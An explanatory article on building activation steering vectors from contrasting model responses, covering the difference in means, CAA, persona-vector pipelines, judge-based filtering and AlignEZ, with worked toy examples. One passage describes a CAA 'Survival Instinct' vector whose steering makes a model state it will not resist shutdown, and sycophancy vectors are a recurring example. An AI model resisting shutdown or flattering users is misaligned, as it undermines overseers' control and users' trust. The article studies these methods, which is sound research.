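# Steering vectors from a model's own contrasting responses

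## What is a steering vector, and why let a model write the examples?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes how a language model behaves when someone adds it to the model's internal state during text generation. The same list can also measure how strongly a behaviour is present. Researchers have made steering vectors for topics, sentiment, refusing requests, and character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They usually make a vector from two sets of text, one that shows the trait and one that does not, and since about 2024 they have increasingly let models write both. This saves human labour, but if the model's examples misrepresent the trait, the vector can carry the same error.

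### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones so far. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). A transformer first turns the token into a long list of numbers, called the embedding. Each layer then computes an update from the current list and the lists of earlier tokens, and adds it to the current list. The list is therefore a running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

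An activation here is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Its length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering experiments, it is 1,600, so each activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. An experimenter can add a vector to the stream too, and later layers will process it just as they process an earlier layer's output.

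The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts correspond to single directions in this space, though a trait like sycophancy is not guaranteed to. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions, but also concludes that steering is unreliable for behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), it is still unclear exactly why steering works.

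### The difference in means and its two uses

Suppose there are $N$ texts that show the trait and $M$ that do not. Run the model over all of them, record the activation $h$ at one layer for each, average within each group, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(x_j^{-})$$

This is the difference in means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives it in this general form and applies it to 50 synthetic texts on each side. The texts often come in contrastive pairs, where the two texts should differ only in whether they show the trait. Then $N = M$, and the result equals the average difference within pairs.

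For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two sycophantic replies give (5, 2) and (7, 4), and two frank replies give (1, 3) and (3, 3). The means are (6, 3) and (2, 3), so $v$ = (4, 0). The second number varied among the sycophantic replies, but its average was the same in both groups, so the second entry of $v$ is 0.

To steer the model, we choose a strength $\alpha$ and add $\alpha v$ to $h$ at the chosen layer as the model generates. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away. To monitor the trait, we compute the projection of $h$ on $v$, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, without changing $h$. In the toy case, a new reply with activation (5, 1) scores 5, which is above the midpoint of 4 between the two groups, so it falls on the sycophantic side.

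*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), following Braun, measures scores from that midpoint and then divides the gap between the two groups' average scores by their typical spread. The result, d′, measures how cleanly the vector separates the examples used to build it, and Braun found that behaviours with better separation are more reliably steerable. But d′ is calculated only from those examples, so it can be just as high when the groups consistently differ in something other than the intended behaviour.

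The formula also doesn't specify where to read the activation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, with about 50 pairs per behaviour. It also notes that writers often use "difference of means" loosely for several methods, including one that subtracts a single pair of prompts without any averaging.

### Where the contrasting examples came from

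Some earlier methods found each steering vector through a separate numerical optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, replaced the optimisation with one subtraction. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and takes the difference between the activations, so it needs no labelled dataset. With a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, against a baseline of about 2%. However, a vector from a single pair captures every difference between the two prompts, including irrelevant ones.

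*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used labelled answers. It rearranged TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of popular false beliefs, into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. The method (ITI) uses simple classifiers to find the attention heads, components that move information between tokens, whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then shifts those outputs in the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true ones. This direction is a difference in means, taken inside the attention heads rather than on the residual stream as a whole. On Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, ITI raised truthfulness on the benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%.

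Most later work builds on Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Each example is a question with two answer options. One question, for instance, is whether the model consents to a plan to make it speak in more slang. The researchers append "(A)" to one copy of the question and "(B)" to the other, and record the residual stream at the letter. Since the question is identical in both copies, its contribution should cancel in the difference between the two recordings. They used 290 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, and argued that using hundreds of varied pairs leaves less noise than using a single pair.

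The vectors shifted Llama 2 Chat's multiple-choice answers and its free-form writing, although large multipliers made the text worse. They could also be used to detect a behavior in the model's activations. In one reply to a request for help with hacking a friend's Instagram account, the activations on "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal vector, while those on the words describing the hack pointed against it.

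Difference in means is no longer the strongest way to use such examples. On the steering benchmark AxBench, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores 75% to 151% higher with a newer contrastive method, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that prompting still beats activation steering overall. Difference in means is still the common baseline and the core of persona vectors. The newer method also needs contrasting examples, so the question of who writes them remains.

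### What labels cost

Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to compute each vector. Most of the effort goes into the examples. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) describe human preference data as expensive and slow to gather, and they want a method that can quickly adapt a model to users with different values. In *Self-Improving Model Steering*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add that a steering method that relies on annotation depends on the quality of the annotators' work, and that the benefit of more annotated data typically levels off.

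Collecting human-labelled examples for one trait can take little work if a benchmark already exists. Li and colleagues located their truthful directions with as few as 40 samples. The work grows when a trait has no benchmark, or when a developer wants vectors for dozens of traits and needs new human judgements for each.

Another, more hopeful reason to ask the model is that it may already have the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues found a 40% difference between how accurately a classifier could identify true answers from LLaMA 7B's activations and how accurately the model answered. Adila and colleagues argue that a model that has only been pretrained has learned enough about preferences from its training text to give a noisy but usable signal. The LLaMA result is decent evidence that a model has knowledge about truth, but much weaker evidence that it knows as much about sycophancy or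 malice, where no trusted reference answer exists to check against.

### Four things a model may supply

The phrase "the model writes the examples" is ambiguous because this kind of steering vector needs four ingredients, and a model can supply any of them.

- The **definition** settles what counts as the trait.
- The **prompts** set up situations in which the trait could appear, and sometimes instruct the model to show it.
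- The **responses** are the texts whose activations go into the averages.
- The **labels** assign each response to the positive or the negative group.

The name of a steering vector doesn't always show which behavior adding it will produce. In the appendices on CAA, the positive instruction for "Survival Instinct" describes the model as not caring about survival, and the rating instructions assign the highest scores to answers that accept shutdown. In the sample answers, adding the vector makes the model say it will not resist being unplugged, so someone who went by the name alone would steer in the wrong direction.

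The target model, whose activations the researchers record, writes nothing in CAA but writes the responses used to build persona vectors. The persona vector method starts with only a plain-language description of a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Another model turns the description into contrasting system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation that describe how the model should respond. The target model then answers questions under each prompt. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the system prompts and a small Llama model wrote 400 responses. The researchers kept a response from the positive side only if its trait rating was above 50, and one from the negative side only if its rating was below 50.

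Two other methods generate their own preference data from the target model's contrasting responses, though neither then simply takes a difference in means. AlignEZ, from Adila and colleagues, has the model describe a helpful and a harmful agent and then answer as each. SIMS, from Zhu and colleagues, samples several answers to a question and ranks them.

| | CAA | Persona vectors | AlignEZ | SIMS |
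|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | People, through their choice of questions | People, in a short description | People name the contrast; the target model fills it in | No written definition; whatever the ranker prefers |
| Prompts | Existing question sets, mostly human-written; GPT-4 for hallucination and refusal | Another model | An existing dataset, plus the target model's descriptions | An existing dataset |
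| Responses | Answer options that come with the questions | Target model | Target model | Target model |
| Labels | An answer key | The system prompt, then a judge model's score | The description in the prompt | A separate preference model, or the target model in one variant |

The methods in the other columns rely less than CAA on human judgement of individual examples. In CAA, anyone can check each answer in the dataset against the key. With persona vectors, a person only has to write a description of the trait, and the resulting vector depends on how several models interpret that description.

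### Misconceptions and random errors

A misconception about a trait is a systematic difference between what the model treats as the trait and what the people using the vector mean by it. The term describes which texts the model produces or picks out when asked for the trait, and implies nothing about the model's inner beliefs.

Suppose you send a friend to buy ripe avocados. A friend in a hurry will pick a hard one now and then, but most will be ripe, and each mistake matters less in a bigger bag. Another friend believes that ripe avocados are the ones with dark skin. This friend shops carefully but still brings home some hard ones, and passes over every ripe avocado of a variety that stays green. Buying a bigger bag doesn't correct this, and neither does asking the same friend to check it.

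The same contrast appears in the arithmetic. As a simplification, write the difference within pair $i$ as $t + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $t$ is the direction people want, $b$ is a constant offset from the model's idea of the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent random slip with mean zero. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives

$$v = t + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times more pairs cut it to a tenth, but the offset $b$ does not change. If a model writes formal text when asked for polite text, ten thousand of its examples will yield a very precise vector for formality rather than politeness.

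Theoretical arguments for self-generated data can assume that this problem doesn't exist. In their analysis of AlignEZ, Adila and colleagues treat the unwanted components of their directions as Gaussian noise with mean zero, which is a reasonable model of random errors but leaves out systematic ones.

Human-made datasets can also have systematic errors, some of which don't come from how people understand the trait. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced their multiple-choice data so that "A" and "B" stood for the trait equally often. Steering still worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter depended on the behaviour.

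People don't always agree on the intended meaning either. Panickssery and colleagues used a system prompt describing "an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good" to elicit sycophancy, but they asked GPT-4 to rate it by how far an answer prioritized matching the user's beliefs over honesty and accuracy. A warm and truthful reply fits the prompt's description and should still get a low sycophancy rating. Whether a vector built from such replies reflects a misconception therefore depends on which meaning its users intended.

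## How does a description of a trait become a vector?

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, along with an automated pipeline for making them. A person describes the trait, and models write the prompts and responses. A judge model then scores the responses, a filter removes those that missed the trait, and the difference in means over the rest gives one vector per layer. Many later papers reuse this pipeline, and a few skip a step, which helps show what that step does.

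### Prompts, questions and a rubric

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, publish the long prompt with which they start the process. A frontier model receives the trait's name and description and has to return, in a single reply, five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and an evaluation prompt for the judge. (Smaller models can write these too, at some cost in steering performance.)

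In each pair, the positive system prompt instructs the target model to show the trait, and the negative one instructs it to avoid the trait and do the opposite. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) uses this positive prompt for impoliteness: "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy." This is as much an instruction to be direct as to be rude. Every wording adds something besides the trait, which is why there are five. Averaging over them reduces the effect of each wording's quirks as long as the quirks differ, but if all five called for directness, the vector would contain it too.

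The questions must not ask for the trait outright. To bring out empathy, for instance, *Neural Transparency* asks how the model would support a close friend who has just lost their job. Both sides get the same questions so that the topic cancels in the subtraction, as in CAA. Usually, half of the forty questions are used to make the vector and the other half are held out to test it, as Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *PERSONA*.

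The questions have to suit the trait, though. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made a risk-taking vector with twelve questions meant for the Big Five, psychologists' five broad dimensions of personality. Three of the questions were about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. A risk-seeking character can hardly answer those without sounding disorganised, so the two sets of replies differed in conscientiousness as well as in risk. Steering with the vector raised the model's self-reported conscientiousness, rather than lowering it as one would expect, and also raised its scores on all the other Big Five scales. So even if you read the responses carefully, you may not be able to predict what a vector made from them will do.

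The evaluation prompt, the last item, contains a definition of the trait in the frontier model's own words. Lu and colleagues' instructions also require all three parts to use the same understanding of the trait. This is sensible, since a judge with a different definition would reject good examples. But if the frontier model misreads the description, the system prompts and the evaluation prompt will probably be wrong in the same way, and the judge will give high scores to responses that fit the misreading.

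### Sampling and scoring the responses

The target model answers each question under each system prompt, usually ten times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. Five prompts, twenty questions and ten samples make 1,000 responses on each side. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same numbers but cuts answers off at 64 tokens, because its target models have only been pretrained and have not learned to end an answer. Other papers use far fewer responses.

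The target model doesn't always follow its system prompt. It may decline the role, or the question may give it little opportunity to express the trait. The judge model therefore reads each response with its question and scores it from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or returns the word REFUSAL. In most of these papers the judge is GPT-4.1-mini. The usual filter keeps positive responses that score above 50 and negative responses below 50.

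*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) reprints judge prompts from the original pipeline, including a separate one for coherence. Responses that score below 50 for coherence are dropped from both sides of the contrast. The coherence prompt tells the judge to ignore correctness, so a fluent but false response can score 100. Without that rule, the filter might remove the confident fabrications that a hallucination vector depends on.

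A cutoff of 50 removes outright failures but keeps weak examples. A positive response scoring 51 and a negative one scoring 49 both pass, and each counts as much in its average as a response scoring 100 or 0.

Kocielnik and colleagues did not use the filter, and some of their sample responses differ in more than the intended trait. When asked about a free afternoon, their OLMo model began its responses in both roles by saying that as an AI it had no personal experiences, so the disclaimer may largely cancel out. Their Ministral model's responses are more worrying. In the risk-seeking role it wrote enthusiastically about casinos and online betting, but in the cautious role it wrote that it had no free time in the usual sense because its existence depended on data. If that pattern held over many questions, the "risk" vector would also contain a contrast between human and AI characters. The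 usual filter would probably not have removed the cautious reply, because the judge only scores how risk-seeking a response is, and that reply is not risk-seeking at all.

The judge's scores seem to track human ratings. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 responses from a steered model on a five-point scale. For each of ten traits, the correlation between GPT-4.1-mini's ratings and the experts' average was between 0.88 and 0.94. This is good agreement, but the experts and the judge used the same rubric, so it is evidence that the judge applies a definition well and little evidence that the definition is right.

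| | System prompts per side | Responses per side | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 5 | 1,000 | Responses whose score fits their side |
| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | 5 | 1,000 | Responses above 50 for both trait and coherence |
| *Neural Transparency* | 5 | 200 | Positives above 50, negatives below 50 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 5 | 60 | Everything |
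| Lu and colleagues | 5 | 2,400 | Traits with at least ten pairs whose scores differ by 50 or more |

### From responses to a vector at each layer

The next step is to run the target model over each remaining prompt and response together, and to record the activation at every layer for every token of the response. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, write out the averaging in full. Let $y$ be a response of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$. Its average activation at layer $\ell$ is

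$$\bar h_\ell(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_\ell^{(t)}(x,y)$$

where $t$ counts only the tokens of the response. The vector at that layer is the difference in means of these averages, taken over the positive and negative responses that passed the filter.

Averaging within each response before averaging across responses gives short and long answers equal weight. It also leaves out the system prompt's tokens, which differ by design between the two sides and often name the trait.

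This doesn't remove the system prompt's influence, however. Each layer draws on the activations of earlier tokens, so the activations over a rude reply can reflect the instruction to be rude as well as the rudeness of the text. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the directions behind values a model expresses by itself with those behind values it expresses on instruction. The part found only in the instructed directions is associated with complying with prompts.

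### An example with two numbers

In an invented example, a model's activations have only two numbers. The first rises with rudeness and the second with apologising, though real activations don't come with labels like this. Three rude responses have average activations (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), and three polite ones have (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 3). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the impoliteness vector is the difference between them, $v$ = (3, 0). The second entry is 0 because the two groups apologise equally on average, even though some responses apologise more than others.

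A new response with activation (2, 5) is fairly polite and very apologetic. Its projection on $v$ is (2 × 3 + 5 × 0) / 3 = 2. The rude and polite group means score 4 and 1, so the new response is below their midpoint of 2.5, on the polite side. Steering towards rudeness with strength 0.5 adds (1.5, 0) to the activation. This changes it to (3.5, 5) and raises its score to 3.5, while the apology number stays at 5.

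Suppose that there was a fourth response on the positive side. The system prompt demanded rudeness, but the model apologised and stayed polite, with activation (1, 6). The judge should have given this a score near 0, and the filter should have removed it. If it slips through, the positive mean becomes (3.25, 3) and

$$v = (3.25, 3) - (1, 2) = (2.25, 1)$$

The vector has turned by about 24 degrees, so adding it now makes the model both ruder and more apologetic. The effect on monitoring is worse. The new response (2, 5) is polite and apologetic, but it counts as impolite because it scores 3.86 on this vector, above the midpoint of 2.96.

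More data would not necessarily fix this. If a share $f$ of the positive responses fail, the vector shifts by

$$\Delta v = f\,(\mu_{\text{fail}} - \mu_{\text{good}})$$

where the two $\mu$ are the mean activations of failed and successful positive responses. Here $f$ is 1/4 and the difference in brackets is (1, 6) − (4, 2) = (−3, 4), so the shift is (−0.75, 1). The number of responses doesn't appear in the formula. One stray failure among a thousand responses does little harm, but a model that fails a quarter of the time in the same way gives the same tilt with a thousand responses as with four.

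### Choosing a layer and a strength

The subtraction gives a vector at every layer, and most papers then steer at just one, usually near the middle. Wu and Henriksson take a layer at about half the model's depth and keep it for all seven of their traits. Feng and colleagues tested five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a fixed strength, and averaged the judge's scores over ten traits:

| Layer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
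|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait score | 50.5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 71.4 | 56.7 |

Almost half of the jump from layer 15 to layer 20 comes from a single trait, carelessness, which scored 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. Testing only layers 15 and 25 would have made the carelessness vector look almost ineffective. The exact layer may matter less than the region, though, since steering towards an outgoing character in another of their experiments gave scores between 80 and 85 at every layer from 18 to 22.

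Stronger steering usually brings out more of the trait, until the text becomes incoherent. Perin and colleagues pick the setting with the highest trait score among those that keep coherence at 70 or above. Angell and colleagues search over layer and strength together. They use a steered model to estimate how often the unsteered one misbehaves, so they want the steered model to misbehave often but otherwise stay close to the original.

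Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the papers scale their vectors differently. Wu and Henriksson multiply the raw difference in means by 2.0, so a trait whose two groups lie further apart gets a larger push. Kocielnik and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 and multiply it by the typical spread of activations along it. Lu and colleagues set the size of the push relative to the average length of activations at that layer. In the toy example, strength 2 adds (6, 0) with the raw vector and (2, 0) with the vector scaled to length 1.

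If the filter and the scores that select the layer and strength use the same rubric, a mistake in the rubric affects all three. Testing on held-out questions guards against a vector that only works on the questions used to make it, but not against a rubric that measures the wrong thing.

### Where the recipes differ

Many steering methods outside persona-vector research read the activation at a single token, often the last. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions of each vector, one from the average over the prompt, one from the average over the response and one from the last prompt token, and used the response average in their experiments. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) gets better results from averaging over the tokens than from reading only the last one, and suggests that the last token's activation is too sensitive to position and punctuation.

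Reading the activation at a single token can still work very well if it's the right token. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares several formatting markers as places to read it. For steering towards moods, the success rate was about 73% with the marker that opens a turn's header and 99% with the marker that closes the header. The best argument for averaging is probably that it avoids having to find the right token.

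**Paired or unpaired means.** *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences, matched for length, topic and syntax. It subtracts within each pair and averages the differences. With complete pairs, this equals the difference between the group means. Filtering breaks the equality when it removes a positive response but keeps its partner, because the topic of their question no longer cancels. The three original pairs in the toy example show the effect if the third question elicits an apology in both responses. If the filter removes only (4, 4), the second entry of $v$ goes from 0 to −1. If it also removes the partner (2, 3), the entry is −0.5. Pairing reduces the error here but discards a good negative example.

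**Logistic regression** is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries to tell the two groups apart. On the original six toy responses, it leads to a different direction from the average difference, (3, 0). Along (3, 0), the closest responses from the two groups lie 1 apart. Along (3, −1), they lie about 1.6 apart, which is the widest gap any direction gives. With no penalty on large weights, logistic regression approaches (3, −1) as training continues. This direction is a better detector for these six responses, but as a steering vector it would also make the model apologise less, even though the two groups apologised equally on average.

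**An opposite or a neutral negative prompt.** For the negative prompt, Lu and colleagues ask for the opposite of the trait, while Angell and colleagues use a standard prompt that only tells the model to be helpful. An opposite usually gives a bigger contrast, but someone has to decide what the opposite is. Wu and Henriksson set optimism against pessimism. A vector from realism to optimism would plausibly differ, and a user who subtracted it would expect a more realistic model rather than a more pessimistic one.

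A neutral prompt avoids this decision, but it introduces other differences between playing a character and answering normally, such as compliance with an instruction about character. Opposing prompts both give the model such an instruction, so a general compliance component should mostly cancel, whereas with a neutral prompt it may not. The better choice probably depends on whether the user wants to move between two extremes or to detect departures from ordinary behaviour.

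### 240 traits at once

The pipeline scales easily because each new trait needs only a description. Lu and colleagues ran it for 240 traits on one model each from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They developed the list of traits and the short descriptions by going back and forth with another model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each trait had five pairs of system prompts and 2,400 responses on each side of the contrast, for a total of more than a million responses per target model, far more than anyone is likely to read.

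Their filter kept a trait if at least ten pairs had scores at least 50 points apart. (The paper calls these system prompt pairs, but each trait had only five of those, so it presumably means matched responses to the same question.) This is stricter than a cutoff at 50 in one way, because a pair scoring 51 and 49 no longer counts, but requiring only ten pairs out of 2,400 is very lenient. The filter also applies to whole traits, and the paper mentions no step that removes individual failures before averaging. Nearly every trait passed. The later analysis has 240 components for Qwen and Llama and 239 for Gemma, which suggests that only one trait failed, and only for Gemma.

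For that analysis, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Four directions account for 70% of the variation among the trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven do in Llama, so vectors with quite different names have a lot in common. The direction that accounts for the most variation runs from traits you would expect of an AI assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter.

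That isn't necessarily a fault, since traits go together in people too, but it makes the vectors' names less informative than they look. A judge with a rubric for bitterness can confirm that the positive responses are bitter and the negative ones are not, but it doesn't check what else differs between them. If the bitter responses also sound generally unlike an assistant, the subtraction puts that difference into the "bitter" vector too.

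## Can the model also decide which response is better?

In the persona-vector pipeline, the target model writes the responses, but a separate judge model usually scores them. AlignEZ and SIMS are attempts to do without that judge. They aim for responses that people would prefer in general, rather than for a single trait. AlignEZ assumes that the model's answer as a helpful agent is better than its answer as a harmful one, without comparing the two. SIMS ranks several answers to the same question, using either a separate preference model or the target model itself. The target model works about as well as the preference model when there are enough answers to choose from.

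### How AlignEZ makes its pairs

Adila and colleagues designed AlignEZ for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The method has four steps.

1. **Descriptions.** For each query, the model completes two sentences that end "Your answer to this query should:". For writing tasks, one calls it a "creative" assistant and the other tells it to pretend to be a "dull and boring" one.
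2. **Responses.** The model answers the query twice, each time with one of its own descriptions in the prompt.
3. **Directions.** AlignEZ drops pairs whose two answers are nearly identical. For each remaining pair it subtracts the activation for the harmful answer from the activation for the helpful one. It stacks these differences as the rows of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of the rows' total squared length. The leading directions form a subspace.
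4. **Editing.** As the model generates new text, AlignEZ adjusts its activations along those directions, to strengthen what goes with helpful answers and weaken what goes with harmful ones.

People still supply the pair of keywords for each task, such as "responsible and safety-first" against "malicious" for dangerous requests. Everything after that depends on how the model interprets the keywords. *AntiPaSTO*, another method without labelled outputs, takes just two contrasting words from a person.

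Singular value decomposition can pick a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose three pairs have differences (4, 0), (1, 4) and (1, −4). Their mean is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. But the squared first coordinates sum to 18 and the squared second coordinates sum to 32, so the leading singular direction is (0, 1). Two of the pairs differ a lot along this direction, but with opposite signs. Keeping two directions recovers the first coordinate, but then the edit also affects the second.

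An advantage of squaring is that swapped pairs don't affect the subspace. If the model accidentally writes the better answer when playing the bad assistant, the difference for that pair changes sign, but its squares stay the same. In a difference in means, the swapped pair would cancel a correct one. The labels are still needed to tell which end of a direction is the helpful one.

### The theorem behind it

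Adila and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of the edit, at the last layer only and without nonlinearities. For a helpful direction $\theta$, it adds to the activation $h$ the part of $h$ that already lies along $\theta$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\langle h, \theta\rangle}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

For a harmful direction it subtracts that part. With perfect directions, this would double the helpful component and remove the harmful one entirely.

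Real directions are mixtures. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of the intended concept in $\theta$, and let $s^2$ be the total variance of the weights of all the other concepts mixed into it. The theorem assumes that these unwanted weights are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The edit then multiplies the expected helpful component by at least

$$1 + \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + s^2}$$

This is 2 without noise and 1.5 when the noise is as strong as the signal. The expected harmful component remaining after removal is at most $s^2/\gamma^2$ times the original, plus a contribution from the other harmful directions. When noise and signal are equal, this second bound no longer guarantees any removal. The average change to unrelated concepts also shrinks as the noise decreases.

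The edit works on average if the directions mostly contain what they should and the rest is random. A shared misconception would violate this condition because its effect isn't random.

The simplified edit also only rescales what is already in the activation. If $h$ has no helpful component, the edit doesn't add one, and if the component is negative, the edit makes it more negative. Adding a fixed steering vector avoids both problems, but it shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not a change is needed.

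### AlignEZ against labelled data

Adila and colleagues tested AlignEZ on four base models (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion) and four types of task. GPT-4 compared the edited model's answers with the unedited model's. For each model and type of task, the score is the net win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the edited model won minus the percentage on which it lost.

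AlignEZ had a positive score in 14 of the 16 combinations, or 87.5%. ITI managed 75% and CAA 56.3%, even though both used labelled data. These percentages ignore the size of the gains, however. The scores for the two larger models look quite different:

| Net win rate over the base model | ITI | CAA | AlignEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths and coding | 2.3 | 43.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense reasoning | 14.3 | −11.6 | 12.1 |
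| Llama 3.1 8B, writing | 5.7 | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dangerous requests | 8.0 | −1.0 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo, maths and coding | 7.0 | 44.2 | 11.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo, commonsense reasoning | 1.3 | 9.1 | 17.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo, writing | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo, dangerous requests | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

AlignEZ is steadier, but its average gain over all 16 combinations is 7.2 points, slightly below CAA's 7.4. Someone who has to deploy a vector untested would prefer AlignEZ, while someone who can test several and keep the best would often prefer CAA here.

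Many of the smaller gains could also be due to chance. Most of the win rates on dangerous requests are whole numbers, which suggests a test set of about 100 prompts. With 30 wins and 25 losses out of 100, the net win rate is 5 points, with a standard error of about 7 points.

It's hard to draw conclusions about labels from this comparison, because the labelled methods used labels that didn't match the tasks. Their vectors came from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. CAA normally uses pairs made for the target behaviour, as in Braun's experiments. AlignEZ had keywords tailored to every task, and these overlapped with the judge's criteria. For writing, the keyword was "creative", and GPT-4 judged "creativity and depth". Label quality is also a problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a competing human-labelled dataset,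 counts hh-rlhf among those with low-quality annotations. A fair test would give CAA a few hundred human-labelled pairs for creative writing, or for correct maths.

The paper's examples of improvement also raise doubts about what the judge rewarded. In one, a customer buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. The base model answers \$250, while the edited model writes out the steps and arrives at \$380. The right answer is \$280, so the edited model is further off. Another example asks how many brothers David has if he has three sisters and each of them has one brother. The correct answer is none, but the base model answers three and the edited model answers that it is impossible to determine. These are only two examples, but in both the edited model's answer sounds more careful and is still wrong.

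For that reason, the tests with checkable answers matter more than their size suggests. For two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, Adila and colleagues contrasted step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, rather than helpful responses with harmful ones. Accuracy on two arithmetic benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points. AlignEZ made almost no difference on FActScore, which checks a model's claims against a knowledge source. Llama 3.1 8B's score went from 0.444 to 0.436. The edit seems to do little harm to accuracy and to help it slightly, which is a much weaker result than the net win rates in maths suggest.

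Another experiment tested how many labels AlignEZ can replace. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With AlignEZ, a Mistral model trained by DPO on 1% of a preference dataset matched one trained by DPO on 25% of it. The model's own pairs help more when labels are scarce. In the first version of the paper, *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024), AlignEZ added 3.0 points to a model trained on 1% of the data but only 0.9 to one trained on 25%.

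The labels in this dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, which scored about 256,000 responses to 64,000 instructions (*UltraFeedback*, 2023), although Adila and colleagues call the dataset ground-truth preference data. The experiment is good evidence that a base model's own pairs can replace some of GPT-4's judgements, but weaker evidence that they can replace human ones.

### Are the "helpful" answers really better?

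AlignEZ has no filter for quality, so Adila and colleagues checked the pairs afterwards with a reward model, which is trained to score responses the way people would. In their main table, which covers two of the four models, the helpful answer scored higher than the harmful one in 56% to 72% of pairs. The range in their appendix is wider, from 46.4% to 73.6%, which contradicts their conclusion that the rate exceeds 55% throughout. The lowest figure is for Llama 3.2 3B on dangerous requests. That row may contain a copying error, because its average rewards are identical to those in the 1B model's row. However, Mistral-Nemo also falls below 55% in maths and coding, at 53.4%.

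Chance would give 50%, so these are noisy pairs. How much would this matter for an ordinary difference in means? Suppose that a share $p$ of the pairs differ by $t$ in the right direction and the rest are the same pairs swapped, with difference $-t$. The average is then

$$p\,t - (1-p)\,t = (2p-1)\,t$$

With $p$ = 0.56 the vector keeps 12% of its length, and with $p$ = 0.72 it keeps 44%. Its direction is unchanged, so a user could compensate with a larger multiplier. This explains how a method can work with pairs that are right only slightly more often than chance. But this explanation assumes that the bad pairs are mirror images of the good ones, which a reward model's ratings can't establish.

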